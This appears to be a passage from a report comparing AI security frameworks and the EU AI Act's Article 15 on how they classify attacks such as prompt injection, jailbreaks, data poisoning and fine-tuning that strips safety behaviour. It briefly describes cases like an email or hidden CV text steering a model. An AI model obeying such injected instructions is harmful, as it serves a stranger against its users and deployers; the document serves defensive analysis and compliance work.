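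*Preparing Defenders of AI Systems*, a review of general and AI-specific frameworks by the industry project Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), found five recurring gaps: threat models for AI, detailed incident response plans, links to other frameworks, supply chain weaknesses, and ways to detect changes in a model's behaviour. It rated ATLAS, NIST's AI taxonomy and NIST's AI risk management framework as the most specific to AI, and concluded that most organisations will need several frameworks. The review doesn't assess how well the frameworks cover hallucinations or abusive content, which were outside its scope. Parts of it are also out of date, such as its call for ATLAS to add prompt injection, which ATLAS now covers in detail.

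The most direct evidence on matching comes from the Japan AI Safety Institute. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, sorted attacks into eleven types by technical method and looked for each type in NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS:

| Attack type | Matching NIST entries | Matching ATLAS entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 4 |
| Data poisoning | 5 | 5 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 |
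| Malicious code in a model file | 0 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning that removes safety behaviour | 0 | 0 |

Kiribuchi and colleagues attribute some of the multiple matches to NIST listing the same attack under each goal. A framework may still cover an attack for which the comparison shows zero matches. NIST discusses fine-tuning that removes refusals but gives it no identifier. The current ATLAS entry for jailbreaks includes this fine-tuning, but the comparison used an older version of ATLAS.

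Other studies found uneven matches too. *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks* (Ogbanufe and Agrawal, 2026) compared 52 ATLAS case studies with OWASP's Top 10. Some OWASP categories rarely appeared in the cases, and no OWASP category covered the steps attackers take to prepare. OWASP lists risks and ATLAS catalogues attackers' steps, so this mismatch is expected and isn't a flaw in either. *MCP-38* (2026), which lists 38 threats to the protocol that connects models to tools, found that a tool that changes its behaviour after approval fits several of OWASP's agentic categories but none precisely.

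Coverage percentages are harder to interpret. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* scored 16 frameworks on 193 threats and ranked OWASP's work on agents first, with 65.3% coverage. According to its abstract, no framework covers a majority of any category, which seems impossible if one covers 65.3% overall. The three-point scale may explain this. If it runs from 1 for no coverage to 3 for full coverage, 65.3% of the maximum is an average score of 1.96, just below the study's expected minimum of 2. On that scale, a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. If no coverage counted as 0% instead, OWASP's score would be about 48%.

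Generative AI also produced the first list of about 1,700 candidate threats, which a specialist then reviewed. The study concentrated on threats distinctive to multi-agent systems, so the ranking is of little use for assessing threats to a single-agent office assistant.

A framework can list a risk that has no defence. *From Models to Services* (2026) compared frameworks with published defences for rented models. OWASP, ATLAS and the Cloud Security Alliance all listed abuse of a service's resources as a risk, but none of the defences in the study addressed it.

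One-to-one matching can also hide an untested attack. Four frameworks have an entry whose name contains "prompt injection", and a simple crosswalk might treat them as equivalent:

- NISTAML.018 includes jailbreaks and excludes indirect injection.
- AML.T0051 includes indirect injection, but ATLAS has a separate entry for jailbreaks.
- LLM01:2026 includes both.
- AITech-1.1 covers only direct injection, though its definition overlaps with Cisco's jailbreak entry.

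If a team recorded a pass for NISTAML.018 after trying only jailbreaks, such a crosswalk would mark all of LLM01 as tested, including indirect injection. A crosswalk should state whether each entry is equivalent to its match, broader, narrower, or only partly overlapping. A pass on a broader entry safely carries over to a narrower one only if the tests covered the narrower one.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

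For some companies, classification will also be a legal matter. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws as threats that providers must address where appropriate, but it doesn't mention prompt injection.

The wording probably covers attack A anyway. Article 15 requires resilience against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities, and the sender of the email fits that description well. The words "shall include" introduce the list of attacks, so the list appears to be a minimum. Stealing a contract is also a confidentiality attack.

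The phrase about adversarial examples fits less clearly. It refers to inputs designed to make the model "make a mistake", and a provider could argue that a model that follows a clear instruction has worked as designed. This argument is weak, because everyone except the attacker would consider it a mistake for the model to obey a stranger. Jailbreaks are harder to place because the person typing may be an authorised user rather than a third party.

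Attack B is the clearest case, because Article 15 names data poisoning. The general requirement should also cover attack C, since an outdated library is a vulnerability of the system even though it has nothing to do with the model. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* gives system manipulation and supply chain compromise as examples of Article 15 threats, but doesn't mention Goal Hijacking, the objective under which Cisco classifies prompt injection. A company relying on those examples could overlook attack A.

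Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, and an assistant that summarises office mail would usually not be one. An LLM that screens job applicants would generally count as high-risk, so hidden text in a CV is a more realistic example of an attack the article would cover. The provider of the screening system would have to meet the requirement even if it paid to use another company's model.

The EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to start applying in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery. There is therefore still time to add an explicit mention of prompt injection to prEN 18282, the draft standard meant to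 support the Act.
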